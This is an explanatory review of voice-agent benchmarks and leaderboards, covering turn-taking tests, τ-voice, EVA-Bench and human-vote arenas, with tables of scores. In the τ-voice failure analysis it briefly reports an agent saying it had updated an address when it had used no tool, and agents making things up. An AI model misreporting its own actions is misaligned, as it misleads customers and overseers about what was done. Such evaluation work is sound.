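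*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) includes the timeline of a simulated call in which a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle. The agent, Google's Gemini Live, starts its greeting while the customer is still explaining that there are two problems. Later the customer cuts in with "Jigsaw first", and the agent stops talking but then stays silent for five seconds. It replies to "Give me a moment", which the customer says to someone else. It talks over "Yeah, that's it", the customer's answer to its own question. It also talks through "mm-hmm", but correctly, because "mm-hmm" is a backchannel, a sound that shows someone is listening without asking for the turn. A "no, wait" at the same point would have required the agent to stop. A transcript that lists the lines in order hides nearly all of these faults.

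*Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* (Uberti and Malkani) explains that earlier voice systems decided when to reply using a turn detector, a tiny model that guesses when the user has finished. If it guesses too soon, it cuts the user off, and if it guesses too late, the system feels slow. GPT-Live has no separate detector, because its voice model listens while it speaks.

### The Full-Duplex-Bench family

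Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues released Full-Duplex-Bench in 2025. It plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and checks whether the model takes the turn. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes the four situations in the benchmark's first version and gives the number of items it ran for each.

| What the user does | What the model should do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in the middle of a sentence | Stay silent | 353 |
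| Says something like "mm-hm" | Not take the turn | 55 |
| Finishes speaking | Start its reply | 119 |
| Interrupts | Respond to the interruption | 200 |

The measure is the turn-over rate, the share of items in which the model takes the turn. A good model has a low rate in the first two situations and a high rate in the other two. The rates are informative only together, because a model that speaks at every silence would score close to 100% when the user has finished but would also wrongly take the turn at nearly every pause.

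*D2* (2026) comes close to this pattern. It turns Qwen3-Omni into a full-duplex model that handles audio in short chunks. The last column shows how often each model correctly stayed silent during a pause in synthetic speech.

| Model | Replied when the user finished | Average delay | Stayed silent during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 80 ms chunks | 99.2% | 0.52 s | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 320 ms chunks | 100% | 0.71 s | 25.5% |
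| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 640 ms chunks | 99.2% | 1.01 s | 55.1% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 85.7% | 5.57 s | 72.2% |

With the shortest chunks, the model spoke during almost four pauses in five. With longer chunks it spoke during fewer pauses, but every reply came half a second later. BayLing-Duplex handled pauses best, but it took more than five seconds to answer, and a model that slow will rarely interrupt anyone. Benchmarks therefore need to report response delay alongside the pause score.

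Version 1.5 tests how the model responds when, while it is speaking, the user interrupts or says "mm-hm", a third person talks to the user, or speech plays in the background. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) replaces the fixed audio with an automated examiner that leads the model through several turns. Its tasks cover everyday situations, corrections, keeping track of details, and safety. *Instruct-FD* (2026) argues that using OpenAI's GPT-Realtime as the examiner makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what GPT-Realtime can do. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), the third version returns to recordings of real people, including their hesitations, and gives the model tasks that need a chain of tool calls (requests to other programs, for example to look up an order).

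Artificial Analysis uses two measures from the first version and two from version 1.5. On its leaderboard, 24 of 36 models score above 90%, so this subset no longer separates good systems well. The firm dropped the subset from its combined index in August 2026. The leader, StepAudio 3 Realtime, scores 98.9% but takes 8.83 seconds to begin an answer on Big Bench Audio.

Scores from different turn-taking tests are also hard to compare because each test defines interruptions and backchannels differently. *TurnBench* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes definitions based on linguists' analysis of conversation.

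### SPEARBench: timing compared with people

Counting every overlap as a mistake makes sense only if people wait for each other to finish. *SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks how people behave, using 5,419 question-and-answer exchanges from a collection of recorded two-person conversations. The model receives the earlier turns and the question as audio and gives its own answer, and a set of programs compares that answer with the human one.

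The table shows five of the eight speakers. The turn-taking score comes from a model trained on human conversations and is higher when the pattern of speech and silence is more predictable. "Matched energy" is the correlation between how energetic the question and the answer sound.

| Speaker | Delay | Answers that overlap the question | Turn-taking score | Matched energy | Variation in pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
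| People | 0.74 s | 33.8% | 4.99 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 1.15 s | 0% | 5.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 2.18 s | 23.6% | 5.33 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.72 s | 0% | 5.34 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Mini-Omni | 1.24 s | 58.1% | 3.10 | −0.02 | 0.13 |

People began answering before the question was over in a third of the exchanges, overlapping it by about half a second on average. SPEARBench still scores fewer overlaps as better, so a model that never overlaps does better on this measure than the people it is supposed to resemble. Several models also scored higher than people on turn-taking. That score rewards typical behavior, and a cautious model can be more typical than any particular person. Mini-Omni's result is easier to interpret, because it talked over most questions and its turn-taking score is far lower.

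UTMOS, a program that rates sound quality, gave the human answers the lowest score, 2.22 out of 5, while the models scored between 3.72 and 4.36. Benchmarks such as URO-Bench also use UTMOS. It evidently rates clean synthetic speech higher than natural human speech, so its scores are of little use for judging conversation.

The comparison of emotion is more useful. People tended to match the energy of the question in their answers. The models barely did this, although most of them matched how positive or negative the question sounded. Most models also varied their pitch much less than people did.

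Thebaud and colleagues have not yet checked SPEARBench against listeners' ratings, and they note that a model's measured delay depends partly on the company's servers. Mini-Omni's average delay and average overlap are both listed as 1,243 milliseconds, which may be a copying error. Each exchange ends with the model's answer, so SPEARBench cannot test whether a model stops when someone interrupts.

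### τ-voice: a phone call with something at stake

τ-voice puts timing and tasks in the same call. Ray and colleagues, most of them at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, started from the text benchmark τ²-bench. They took 278 of its tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telephone company. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database, and a caller asks it for something such as an exchange or a new flight. A task counts as a success if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has told the caller what it had to.

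GPT-4.1 writes the simulated caller's lines, including "um" and "uh", and a speech synthesis program speaks them in one of seven voices with different accents and characters. The simulator then adds street noise, car horns or coughs, drops small pieces of the audio, and compresses the rest as a telephone line would. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt the agent or say "mm-hm".

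Running the simulated call live would force Ray and colleagues to use a fast, weak model for the caller, so they cut the call into short steps. In each step, both sides send and receive 200 milliseconds of audio. The voice services they tested measure time by the audio they receive instead of by a clock, so the simulation can pause between steps while the caller's model runs. The agent receives the same sound as it would in an uninterrupted call.

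Each system took the calls under two conditions. In the clean condition, callers had American accents and never interrupted, and the audio had telephone compression but no background noise. The realistic condition added other accents, interruptions and background noise. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the clean result first.

| System | Shop | Airline | Telephone company | Average |
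|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |
| xAI's Grok voice agent | 48 / 39 | 46 / 36 | 58 / 40 | 51 / 38 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 71 / 45 | 48 / 40 | 28 / 21 | 49 / 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, native audio | 45 / 30 | 28 / 30 | 20 / 18 | 31 / 26 |

Voice agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks in clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text. As with VERA, much of that gap reflects reasoning rather than speech. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, completed 54% in text, only three points more than the best voice agent in clean audio. On the telephone company's tasks, xAI's voice agent beat GPT-4.1 by 24 points.

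Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the shop tasks to find out which ones lower scores in realistic calls. Noise lowered each system's score by two to four points. Accents lowered Google's score by one point, OpenAI's by 11 and xAI's by 18. Interruptions and similar behavior lowered Google's score by 11 points and OpenAI's by 14, while xAI's rose by four. With 114 tasks, chance could produce the smaller differences, so the effect of noise is uncertain. xAI's trouble with accents is probably real, and it would put callers with those accents at a serious disadvantage.

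### Reacting to everything or to too little

τ-voice also scores the conversation itself, using four measures. Latency averages the time an agent takes to reply and the time it takes to stop when interrupted. Responsiveness averages how often it replies to the caller and how often it stops within two seconds of an interruption. The interruption rate is the number of times it cuts in, as a share of the caller's turns. Selectivity is how often it correctly ignores "mm-hm", coughs, and remarks to other people.

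| System, realistic calls | Latency | Responsiveness | Interruption rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI's Grok voice agent | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, native audio | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 never missed a turn, because it reacted to almost everything, including coughs. Google's agent was better at ignoring such sounds but failed to react properly to about three in ten turns and interruptions. Full-Duplex-Bench's pauses show the same trade-off. xAI's agent had the best completion rate despite interrupting callers almost once per turn, so that rate alone would not show how unpleasant the agent may be to talk to.

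### Later scores and the second version

Sierra's article *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score on the benchmark's original 278 tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The first score was from an early GPT-Realtime and the second from Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which reasons before it speaks. Grok's result accounted for 29 points of the increase.

Even on one version, results depend on who runs the test. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that the same Grok model completed 52.1% of the 278 tasks when Artificial Analysis ran them. Sierra keeps its official caller voices private, and Artificial Analysis made its own from adapted descriptions, so the two sets of callers sounded different. It is unclear whether this explains the 15-point gap.

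In October 2026, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026) reported 74.5% for GPT-Live-1 and 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0 without naming the benchmark version. SpaceXSI is the new name of xAI. The same two figures appear on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard under τ-Voice 2.0, a different test from the one that produced the 67%.

| | First version, as published | τ-Voice 2.0, as Artificial Analysis runs it |
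|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 278 | 150, with 50 per domain |
| Model that writes the caller's lines | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort |
| Caller's voices | Seven | Two |
| Time limit per call | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Calls in which the caller contradicts its instructions | Stay in the results | Discarded and run again, up to three times |

Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not comparable. Three older models score about the same on both. GPT-Realtime from August 2025, for example, scored 30% in Sierra's article and 30.4% on the new version. Stronger systems might still gain more from a longer call or a more consistent caller. GPT-5's 85% in text also comes from the first version, so it can't be compared with the newer voice scores to measure the remaining gap between voice and text.

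The late-2026 leaderboard gives these scores, in percent:

| System | τ-Voice 2.0 | Full-Duplex-Bench subset | Big Bench Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1, high effort | 82.8 | – | 99.5 |
| Gemini 4 Live, high effort | 75.0 | 94.5 | 98.3 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 74.5 | 94.9 | 90.1 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low effort | 59.3 | 97.3 | 89.0 |
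| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 54.6 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 47.6 | 94.1 | 98.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high effort | 39.8 | 95.3 | 96.6 |

Qwen Audio and GPT-Realtime-2 do very well on turn-taking and on short reasoning questions, but Qwen Audio completes only about half of the customer-service calls and GPT-Realtime-2 about two-fifths. These calls require the agent to follow a policy and use tools correctly over many turns, which the other two tests don't cover.

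### The special settings for GPT-Live-1

GPT-Live-1 delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page. On τ-Voice 2.0, the backend is either Astra or Sol, and it looks up orders and changes the database while the voice model talks to the caller.

Artificial Analysis runs GPT-Live-1 with the settings that Sierra chose for it, which differ in two ways from those used for other systems. The voice model gets the prompt that all systems share, plus extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to the backend. The simulated caller also has "realtime generation" on, which probably means that it has to produce its speech as the call runs, without the pauses that the original design allowed.

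The extra instructions are reasonable, since a business using GPT-Live-1 would probably write something similar. But no other system got a prompt adapted to its design, so GPT-Live-1's 2.9-point lead over Grok Voice 3.0 isn't a like-for-like comparison. The lead is also small, given that each score comes from three runs of 150 tasks and would have a margin of error of about four points each way if all 450 calls were independent.

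GPT-Live-1 completed 74.5% of the tasks with Astra at medium effort and 59.3% with Sol at low effort. The voice model was the same in both cases, so most of the 15-point difference must come from the text model and its effort setting.

### EVA-Bench: accuracy and experience

*EVA-Bench*, from the software company ServiceNow, scores each call separately on accuracy and experience. It has 213 scenarios in airline service, human resources for hospital staff, and computer support. A call passes on accuracy if the database is exactly right, the agent kept to its policies and the facts, and it spoke important details such as confirmation codes correctly. An audio judge checks those details in the recording. A call passes on experience if the agent's timing was good, its replies were short enough, and the conversation kept moving.

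The benchmark runs each scenario five times and reports three figures. The first is the share of all calls that pass. The second is the share of scenarios that pass at least once. The third estimates the chance of passing five times in a row:

$$\text{pass}^5 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i^{\,5}$$

Here $N$ is the number of scenarios and $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of the five calls on scenario $i$ that passed. An agent that passes four calls out of five has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all of the next five.

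The study tested seven pipelines, three end-to-end models, and two hybrids that process audio directly but use separate speech synthesis. The table shows results for five of the 12 systems, in percent.

| System | Accuracy: all calls | Accuracy: at least once | Accuracy: five in a row | Experience: all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with GPT-5.4 | 50 | 81 | 22 | 1 |
| Pipeline with Gemini 3 Flash | 49 | 73 | 27 | 2 |
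| GPT-Realtime-1.5, end-to-end | 47 | 71 | 28 | 57 |
| Hybrid with Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | 81 | 16 | 0 |
| Pipeline with Qwen3.5-27B | 21 | 52 | 3 | 27 |

No system passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and experience. The most accurate pipelines failed on timing because they took more than five seconds to reply when they had to use a tool. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was almost as accurate and far quicker. It completed more tasks than the GPT-5.4 pipeline (74% against 61%) but was worse at following policies and sticking to facts. τ-voice detects such mistakes only if they change the database or something the agent had to say.

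The low experience scores are weaker evidence about pipelines in general than they seem, because every system used its software's default turn detection and none of the pipelines used common techniques for cutting delay, such as saying something before a tool call. *EVA-Bench* acknowledges that tuning would probably raise the scores.

Riley reports that Grok Voice 3.0 has since scored 74% for accuracy, compared with 50% for the best system in the original study, and that no model did better on accuracy and experience combined.

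*EVA-Bench* also repeated 90 scenarios with a French-accented caller and with coffee-shop noise. The pipelines' task completion rate fell by about 10 points with the accent, 10 with the noise, and 19 with both. The end-to-end models lost at most about five points on average, even with both. Billa found the opposite with simple questions. One likely reason is that a system can mishear a few words and still identify the topic of a question, but it has to get a confirmation code exactly right.

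### How realistic the caller is

Both benchmarks depend on a program behaving like a customer. For EVA-Bench, seven reviewers examined 50 airline calls and judged every caller realistic, natural-sounding and faithful to its goal. But automatic checks on a larger set found that about 12% of calls had to be rerun because of the caller, which had nearly always strayed from its instructions. The first version of τ-voice had no such check, and Ray and colleagues blamed the caller for 14 of the 91 failed calls they sampled.

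The simulated calls are also easier than real ones. In τ-voice, the caller has perfect memory and more patience than a real person, and the company's tools respond instantly. The caller reads the agent's words from a transcript, so an agent would not be penalized for mumbling a confirmation code. This matters little for the systems tested, because annotators found the agent's speech intelligible in all 91 calls, but it would have mattered a lot for the pipeline in S³-Bench, which garbled many of its spoken answers. EVA-Bench's caller listens to the agent's audio but rarely interrupts, so it does little to test the agent's ability to stop speaking.

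Both benchmarks use synthetic voices for accented callers, and neither separates the effect of the accent from that of the voice. EVA-Bench's French-accented caller has a different voice from its usual caller. τ-voice's callers also differ in personality, and an impatient caller may be harder to serve regardless of accent.

Newer benchmarks make the caller more difficult. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), the caller changes, withdraws or adds requests while the tools are still running, and interrupts the agent as it reads out results. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 calls to a financial company, and about a third of the callers put pressure on the agent. On some calls, the agent should refuse. Call centers often count how many calls the agent handles without passing them to a person, so a call in which it gives in to a fraudster would count as a success.

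### How much results vary between runs

Ray and colleagues ran the shop tasks twice. In the main results, GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 71% of them in clean audio, and the best score with both runs pooled was 68%. If GPT-Realtime-1.5 also had the best pooled score, it completed about 65% in the second run. The 3-point gap between xAI's agent (38%) and OpenAI's (35%) in the original study therefore means little.

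On the EVA-Bench measures that a model grades, 40% to 80% of the variation came from differences between calls for the same scenario, and 5.5% to 37.5% came from the judge model. The researchers interpret the differences between calls as unreliability in the agent. Some must come from the caller, because it is also a language model and will phrase the same request differently each time, even if it sticks to its goal.

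A benchmark's tasks can also contain errors. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench lists known problems, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. τ-voice uses a later version, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement mentions further fixes. Any remaining errors can't explain most of the gap, since GPT-5 completed 83% of the airline tasks in text.

### Hearing, reasoning or timing

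Ray and colleagues picked two groups of tasks to examine failures. In one, text models succeeded but most voice agents failed even in clean audio. In the other, most voice agents succeeded in clean audio but failed in realistic audio. Two people labeled the first serious error in each of the 91 failed calls. They agreed on 76 and settled the rest by discussion.

| First serious error | Failed in clean audio | Failed only in realistic audio |
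|---|---|---|
| Agent: faulty logic | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: misheard something | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: stopped responding | 1 | 4 |
| Agent: ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Caller | 9 | 5 |

Of the 77 failures that were the agent's fault, 26 began with mishearing, 41 with faulty logic or made-up information, and 10 with silence or a timeout. In one call, the agent said it had updated an address when it had not used any tool.

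Labeling only the first error probably inflates the share of failures attributed to mishearing. Callers have to identify themselves at the start, and agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out. A call that fails there never gets far enough for the agent to misapply a refund rule. Better hearing would therefore fix fewer calls than the table suggests.

*Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), the abstract of a QCon AI talk by Ray, gives a very different breakdown. It attributes 94.8% of agent failures to problems with general conversational skills: taking turns, repairing misunderstandings, confirming what was said and handling interruptions. That percentage matches 73 of the 77 failures, so it may be a new count of the same calls. The two breakdowns are compatible if an agent that mishears an email address and never reads it back counts as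 failing at repair. But the abstract's categories are broad enough to include most of what goes wrong on a phone call, so the figure doesn't show that better timing would fix 95% of failures.

EVA-Bench's results also suggest that mishearing contributes to failed tasks, at least in pipelines. Across its seven pipelines, the share of names, codes and dates that speech recognition got right correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. However, seven is a small sample, and the pipelines with better speech recognition may also have had better language models.

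Testing the causes one at a time is a more direct way to separate them. Artificial Analysis now runs τ-Entity, in which the agent phones a customer to collect a single missing detail, such as a medication or an email address, and needs almost no reasoning to do so. The agent passes a task only if it gets the detail exactly right all three times, in ordinary audio, on a bad line and with heavily distorted speech. An agent that got each call right 80% of the time would pass about half the tasks if its errors were independent. In τ-Banking, by contrast, the agent must search 698 documents for the bank's policies before it can act. An agent that does well on τ-Entity and badly on τ-Banking probably hears customers well enough but has trouble finding or applying the rules.

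## Blind calls with human voters and combined rankings

The simulated customers in τ-voice and EVA-Bench can show whether a voice agent completes the task, but not whether a person would want to talk to it again. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) introduced a test in which each person calls two unnamed systems about the same matter and then chooses between them.

### Two calls and a vote

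In the example round from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, the participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient who wants a dental check-up. She has a member number and date of birth to give, and should ask for Tuesday at 9:30, or the earliest free morning if that slot is taken. She should also have the receptionist read the booking back. Both systems get the same instructions to act as Alex, a receptionist, and the same tools for finding the patient's record, checking the calendar and booking.

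After the second call, the participant must pick the conversation they preferred and can't declare a tie. They also answer diagnostic questions, which don't count towards the vote. A third party supplies and screens the participants, who are paid. Of the 35 scenarios, 15 require an action such as a booking, and the other 20 only require information, such as a pool's Sunday hours.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* listed 21 systems at launch, with 14,370 appearances in total. Each vote compares two systems, so there were roughly 7,200 votes.

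Language models grade whether a system completed its task. One reads the transcript and removes calls in which the participant strayed from the scenario. Another compares the system's final tool calls with what the participant asked for. It accepts a plausible misspelling of a name that the participant never spelled out, which makes the test more forgiving than τ-Entity. The margins of error suggest that each of the most-tested systems has about 300 graded calls.

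### Liked systems and reliable systems

The table shows some of the launch results. Most ratings have a margin of error of nearly 30 points each way. GPT-Realtime-1.5 is fixed at 1,000.

| System | Preference rating | Rank of 21 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal effort | 1,046 | 1 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high effort | 1,014 | 2 | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1,000 | 3 | 85.1% |
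| ElevenLabs Agents (pipeline) | 937 | 5 | 90.5% |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | 917 | 6 | 57.1% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, high effort | 908 | 9 | 94.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high effort | 892 | 11 | 91.5% |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 699 | 21 | 77.8% |

Participants liked Gemini best, although it failed a quarter of its tasks. Grok failed only about 5%, but Gemini's 138-point lead over Grok in preference ratings implies that people would choose Gemini 69% of the time. Across all 21 systems, the rank correlation between preference and task success is only 0.29.

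Part of the disagreement arises because the overall rating includes the 20 scenarios without tools, in which the system has no action to get wrong. If participants get every scenario equally often, 57% of the votes come from such calls. Artificial Analysis also computes a rating from the 15 tool-using scenarios alone, which is fairer to compare with task success.

The rest arises because callers can't always tell whether the system did what they asked. Artificial Analysis notes that some conversations sound successful even though the final tool call failed. Joanne hears Alex read back a day and time, but she can't check the clinic's calendar. A real patient would discover the mistake when she arrived for an appointment that didn't exist. The participant votes long before that and doesn't need the dental appointment.

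The pipeline from ElevenLabs came fifth in preference and third in task success, so a system can please callers without using a single model to handle speech from end to end. Inworld's pipeline came 19th in preference and completed 69.9% of its tasks, although the leaderboard lists the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for both. The speech components and the software that connects them may account for the gap, but the language models may also differ, because the announcement names GPT-4o mini for ElevenLabs.

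### What a vote rewards

Artificial Analysis reviewed some of the conversations and found that the preferred systems tended to answer quickly, sound more natural and make fewer strange noises. It also reports that preference generally rises as time to first audio falls. The trend is weak on the late-2026 leaderboard, where speed and preference have a rank correlation of about 0.2 across 25 systems. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at high effort is the slowest, at 2.99 seconds, and ties for second in preference.

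This doesn't mean that callers tolerate delay. Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio on Big Bench Audio's reasoning questions, and a model that takes three seconds to start answering a logic puzzle about liars may answer a question about yoga classes at once. Delays measured in the arena calls themselves would be a better test.

Scale AI runs a rival arena with different controls. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arena, which runs inside ChatLab, the company's chat platform, where people use voice models for their own purposes. On fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, the platform offers two replies and asks the user which is better. It holds both replies until each model has started to respond, so speed has little influence on the vote. It pairs only voices of the same apparent gender, and it never uses the user's accustomed voice, which would reveal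 the model. Artificial Analysis describes no control for the gender of the voice, so a vendor's choice of voice may affect its arena rating.

Voters in Voice Showdown tended to prefer longer replies, whereas listeners in Cho and colleagues' study complained that answers were too long. One likely reason is that ChatLab shows a transcript next to the audio, so users can skim a long answer. The researchers also publish ratings adjusted for length and formatting, which raise Grok Voice from 1,024 to 1,093, close behind the leader, GPT-4o Audio, at 1,102. However, the adjustment treats length only as style, and a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more.

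After each vote on spoken replies, users can say whether the losing model misheard them, gave a poor answer or sounded worse. They blamed mishearing for 38% of the losses on prompts under ten seconds. They blamed poor answers for 23% of losses on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn onwards. A vote on a two-minute call to a dentist therefore depends on different qualities from a vote late in a long conversation.

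The two arenas rank GPT-Realtime-1.5 and the older GPT Realtime in opposite order. Artificial Analysis' participants preferred GPT-Realtime-1.5 by 56 points, but in Voice Showdown it came last of six, 42 points below its predecessor. Gosai, Gu and colleagues trace about half of its losses there to misunderstood audio. It answered around 20% of non-English prompts in English and handled short, noisy recordings badly. One user said it mistook a Nigerian language for incoherent speech and recommended mental health assistance. Over a third of Voice Showdown's comparisons are in languages other than English, while Artificial Analysis' published scenarios are in English, so each result could be right for that arena's callers.

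### Four versions of one index

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a single score, the Speech to Speech Index, and has changed the formula three times. Each version weights its tests equally.

| Version | Start | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June 2026 | Big Bench Audio, Full-Duplex-Bench subset, τ-voice |
| 1.1 | August 2026 | The same three, plus arena preference |
| 2.0 | August 2026 | Big Bench Audio, τ-voice, arena preference, task success |
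| 2.1 | December 2026 | The same four, with τ-Voice 2.0 in place of the first version |

Artificial Analysis gives the date of the last change in the Japanese edition of its methodology, *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*. The date matters because the scores in the leaderboard's τ-Voice 2.0 column seem to come from the first version. GPT-Realtime-2 has 39.8% in that column, the same score that Artificial Analysis published in June, so the 74.5% for GPT-Live-1 and 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0 are probably first-version scores too.

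An arena rating has no fixed zero, so Artificial Analysis converts it into the expected share of wins against an imaginary system rated 800:

$$\text{arena score} = \frac{100}{1 + 10^{(800 - R)/400}}$$

Here $R$ is the system's rating when it qualified for publication, and the index does not update it afterwards. A rating of 800 gives 50, 1,000 gives 76 and 1,100 gives 85. Raising the rating from 1,000 to 1,100 therefore adds only about two points to the index.

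A system qualifies once it has 100 appearances and a margin of error of at most 75 points. For a system rated 1,000, that margin covers arena scores from 67 to 83, a range worth four points on the index. Early ratings can also change a lot. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus rose from 699 at launch, after 186 appearances, to 844 on the latest leaderboard, an increase of more than three times its original margin of 40. More votes, new opponents and the refitting of all the arena results in December could each have contributed.

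### What the change does to the ranking

Scores published while version 2.0 was in use allow a direct comparison of the two formulas. *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, lists every score both formulas need for 19 systems. For GPT-Realtime-2, the June formula gives (96.6 + 95.3 + 39.8) / 3 = 77.2, which matches the index published that month. The table shows the top systems and some of those that moved furthest.

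| System | June formula | Rank | Version 2.0 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 89.0 | 1 | 86.9 | 1 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 86.5 | 2 | 83.2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 86.1 | 3 | 82.6 | 3 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 84.1 | 4 | 69.5 | 12 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 81.9 | 5 | 80.1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 72.6 | 11 | 74.5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high effort | 69.5 | 14 | 72.0 | 9 |
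| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal effort | 56.6 | 19 | 64.2 | 16 |

The top three keep their ranks, but Qwen Audio drops eight places. Although it had the best turn-taking and reasoning scores of the 19, callers liked it least of all the systems in the arena. The two versions of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came first and third in preference despite having the two lowest turn-taking scores of the 19, 72.3% and 74.3%.

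Either callers forgive a system that speaks during their pauses, or the recorded pauses in Full-Duplex-Bench differ from the ones people make when booking a dentist appointment. We can't tell which from the votes, because they don't include the caller's reason, such as an interruption or a metallic voice.

The removed turn-taking test was the only part of the index that scored timing by itself. Timing still affects the index through the arena vote, and through τ-voice when an interruption causes a task to fail. The turn-taking test had given most systems similar scores, though it penalized the two Gemini models.

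Adding the votes gave the index its only direct measure of how a reply sounds. A judge can grade Big Bench Audio from a transcript, and task success from a transcript and a tool log. Success on τ-voice depends mostly on a database. Three-quarters of the score would stay the same if every system spoke in a monotone that callers could still understand. Only the votes, which make up the remaining quarter, reflect the quality of the voice, and they also reflect speed and wording.

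### Phonic 1, first on the index

In mid-October, Riley reported that Grok Voice 3.0 led the index with 86.9. Phonic's Phonic 1 then passed it with 87.1. In the same table, Phonic 1 had a preference rating of 1,012, the seventh highest of the 23 systems with a rating. The arena has more entries because it includes pipelines that this table omits.

| Part of the index | Phonic 1 | Grok Voice 3.0 |
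|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| τ-voice | 79.9 | 71.6 |
| Arena score (rating) | 77.2 (1,012) | 81.6 (1,059) |
| Task success in the arena | 92.3 | 94.8 |
| Average of these figures | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Grok's published 86.9 is slightly above the average here, presumably because its frozen rating was higher than the one on display.

Phonic 1 ranked first because of its results with simulated callers. Grok did better on both measures when people made the calls, and the ratings imply that 57% of callers would choose it over Phonic 1. Phonic 1's overall lead of 0.2 points is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the arena score alone. A company choosing a system for complicated refunds would still have a good reason to pick Phonic 1, because its completion rate on the τ-voice tasks was eight percentage points higher.

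Phonic 1 has no turn-taking score, so the June formula can't rank it. It would have needed 88.3% on the turn-taking test to tie Grok. Two-thirds of the systems tested score above 90%, so Phonic 1 would probably have led under either formula.

By early December, Phonic 1.1 was first. The latest leaderboard gives these figures:

| System | Index | Preference rating | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
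| Phonic 1.1, high effort | 90.1 | 1,051 | 93.0% |
| Phonic 1, high effort | 88.9 | 1,014 | 93.8% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 1,062 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 4 Live, high effort | 84.7 | 949 | 90.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 83.3 | 984 | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 76.0 | 1,063 | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal effort | 62.8 | 1,078 | 74.1% |

Phonic 1 gained 1.8 points and Grok lost 1.4, although neither system's arena results changed much. The switch to τ-Voice 2.0 probably caused these changes. If the index uses the displayed ratings, its averages imply that Phonic 1 scored about 85% on the new test, Grok about 67%, and GPT-Live-1 about 80% with Astra and 75% with Sol. On those estimates, GPT-Live-1 leads Grok by about 14 points instead of three, and the gap between its two backend models is six points instead of 15.

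Gemini 3.8 Live is the hardest model to represent with a combined score. In the arena's calls with people, it ranks joint second in preference and second in task success, but it scores 30.1% on τ-voice. The arena's tasks are much easier. Artificial Analysis' example bookings last two to three minutes, while a τ-voice agent must apply a policy document to a caller with several requests. The combined score of 76.0 hides both the model's excellent results on easier calls and its poor results on harder ones.

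### Do lab scores predict what people like?

As a rough check across the 25 systems with arena results on the latest leaderboard, preference has a rank correlation of about 0.13 with Big Bench Audio scores and about 0.42 with task success. Callers seem to care whether the task gets completed, but a system's score on short logic puzzles barely predicts whether they will enjoy the call.

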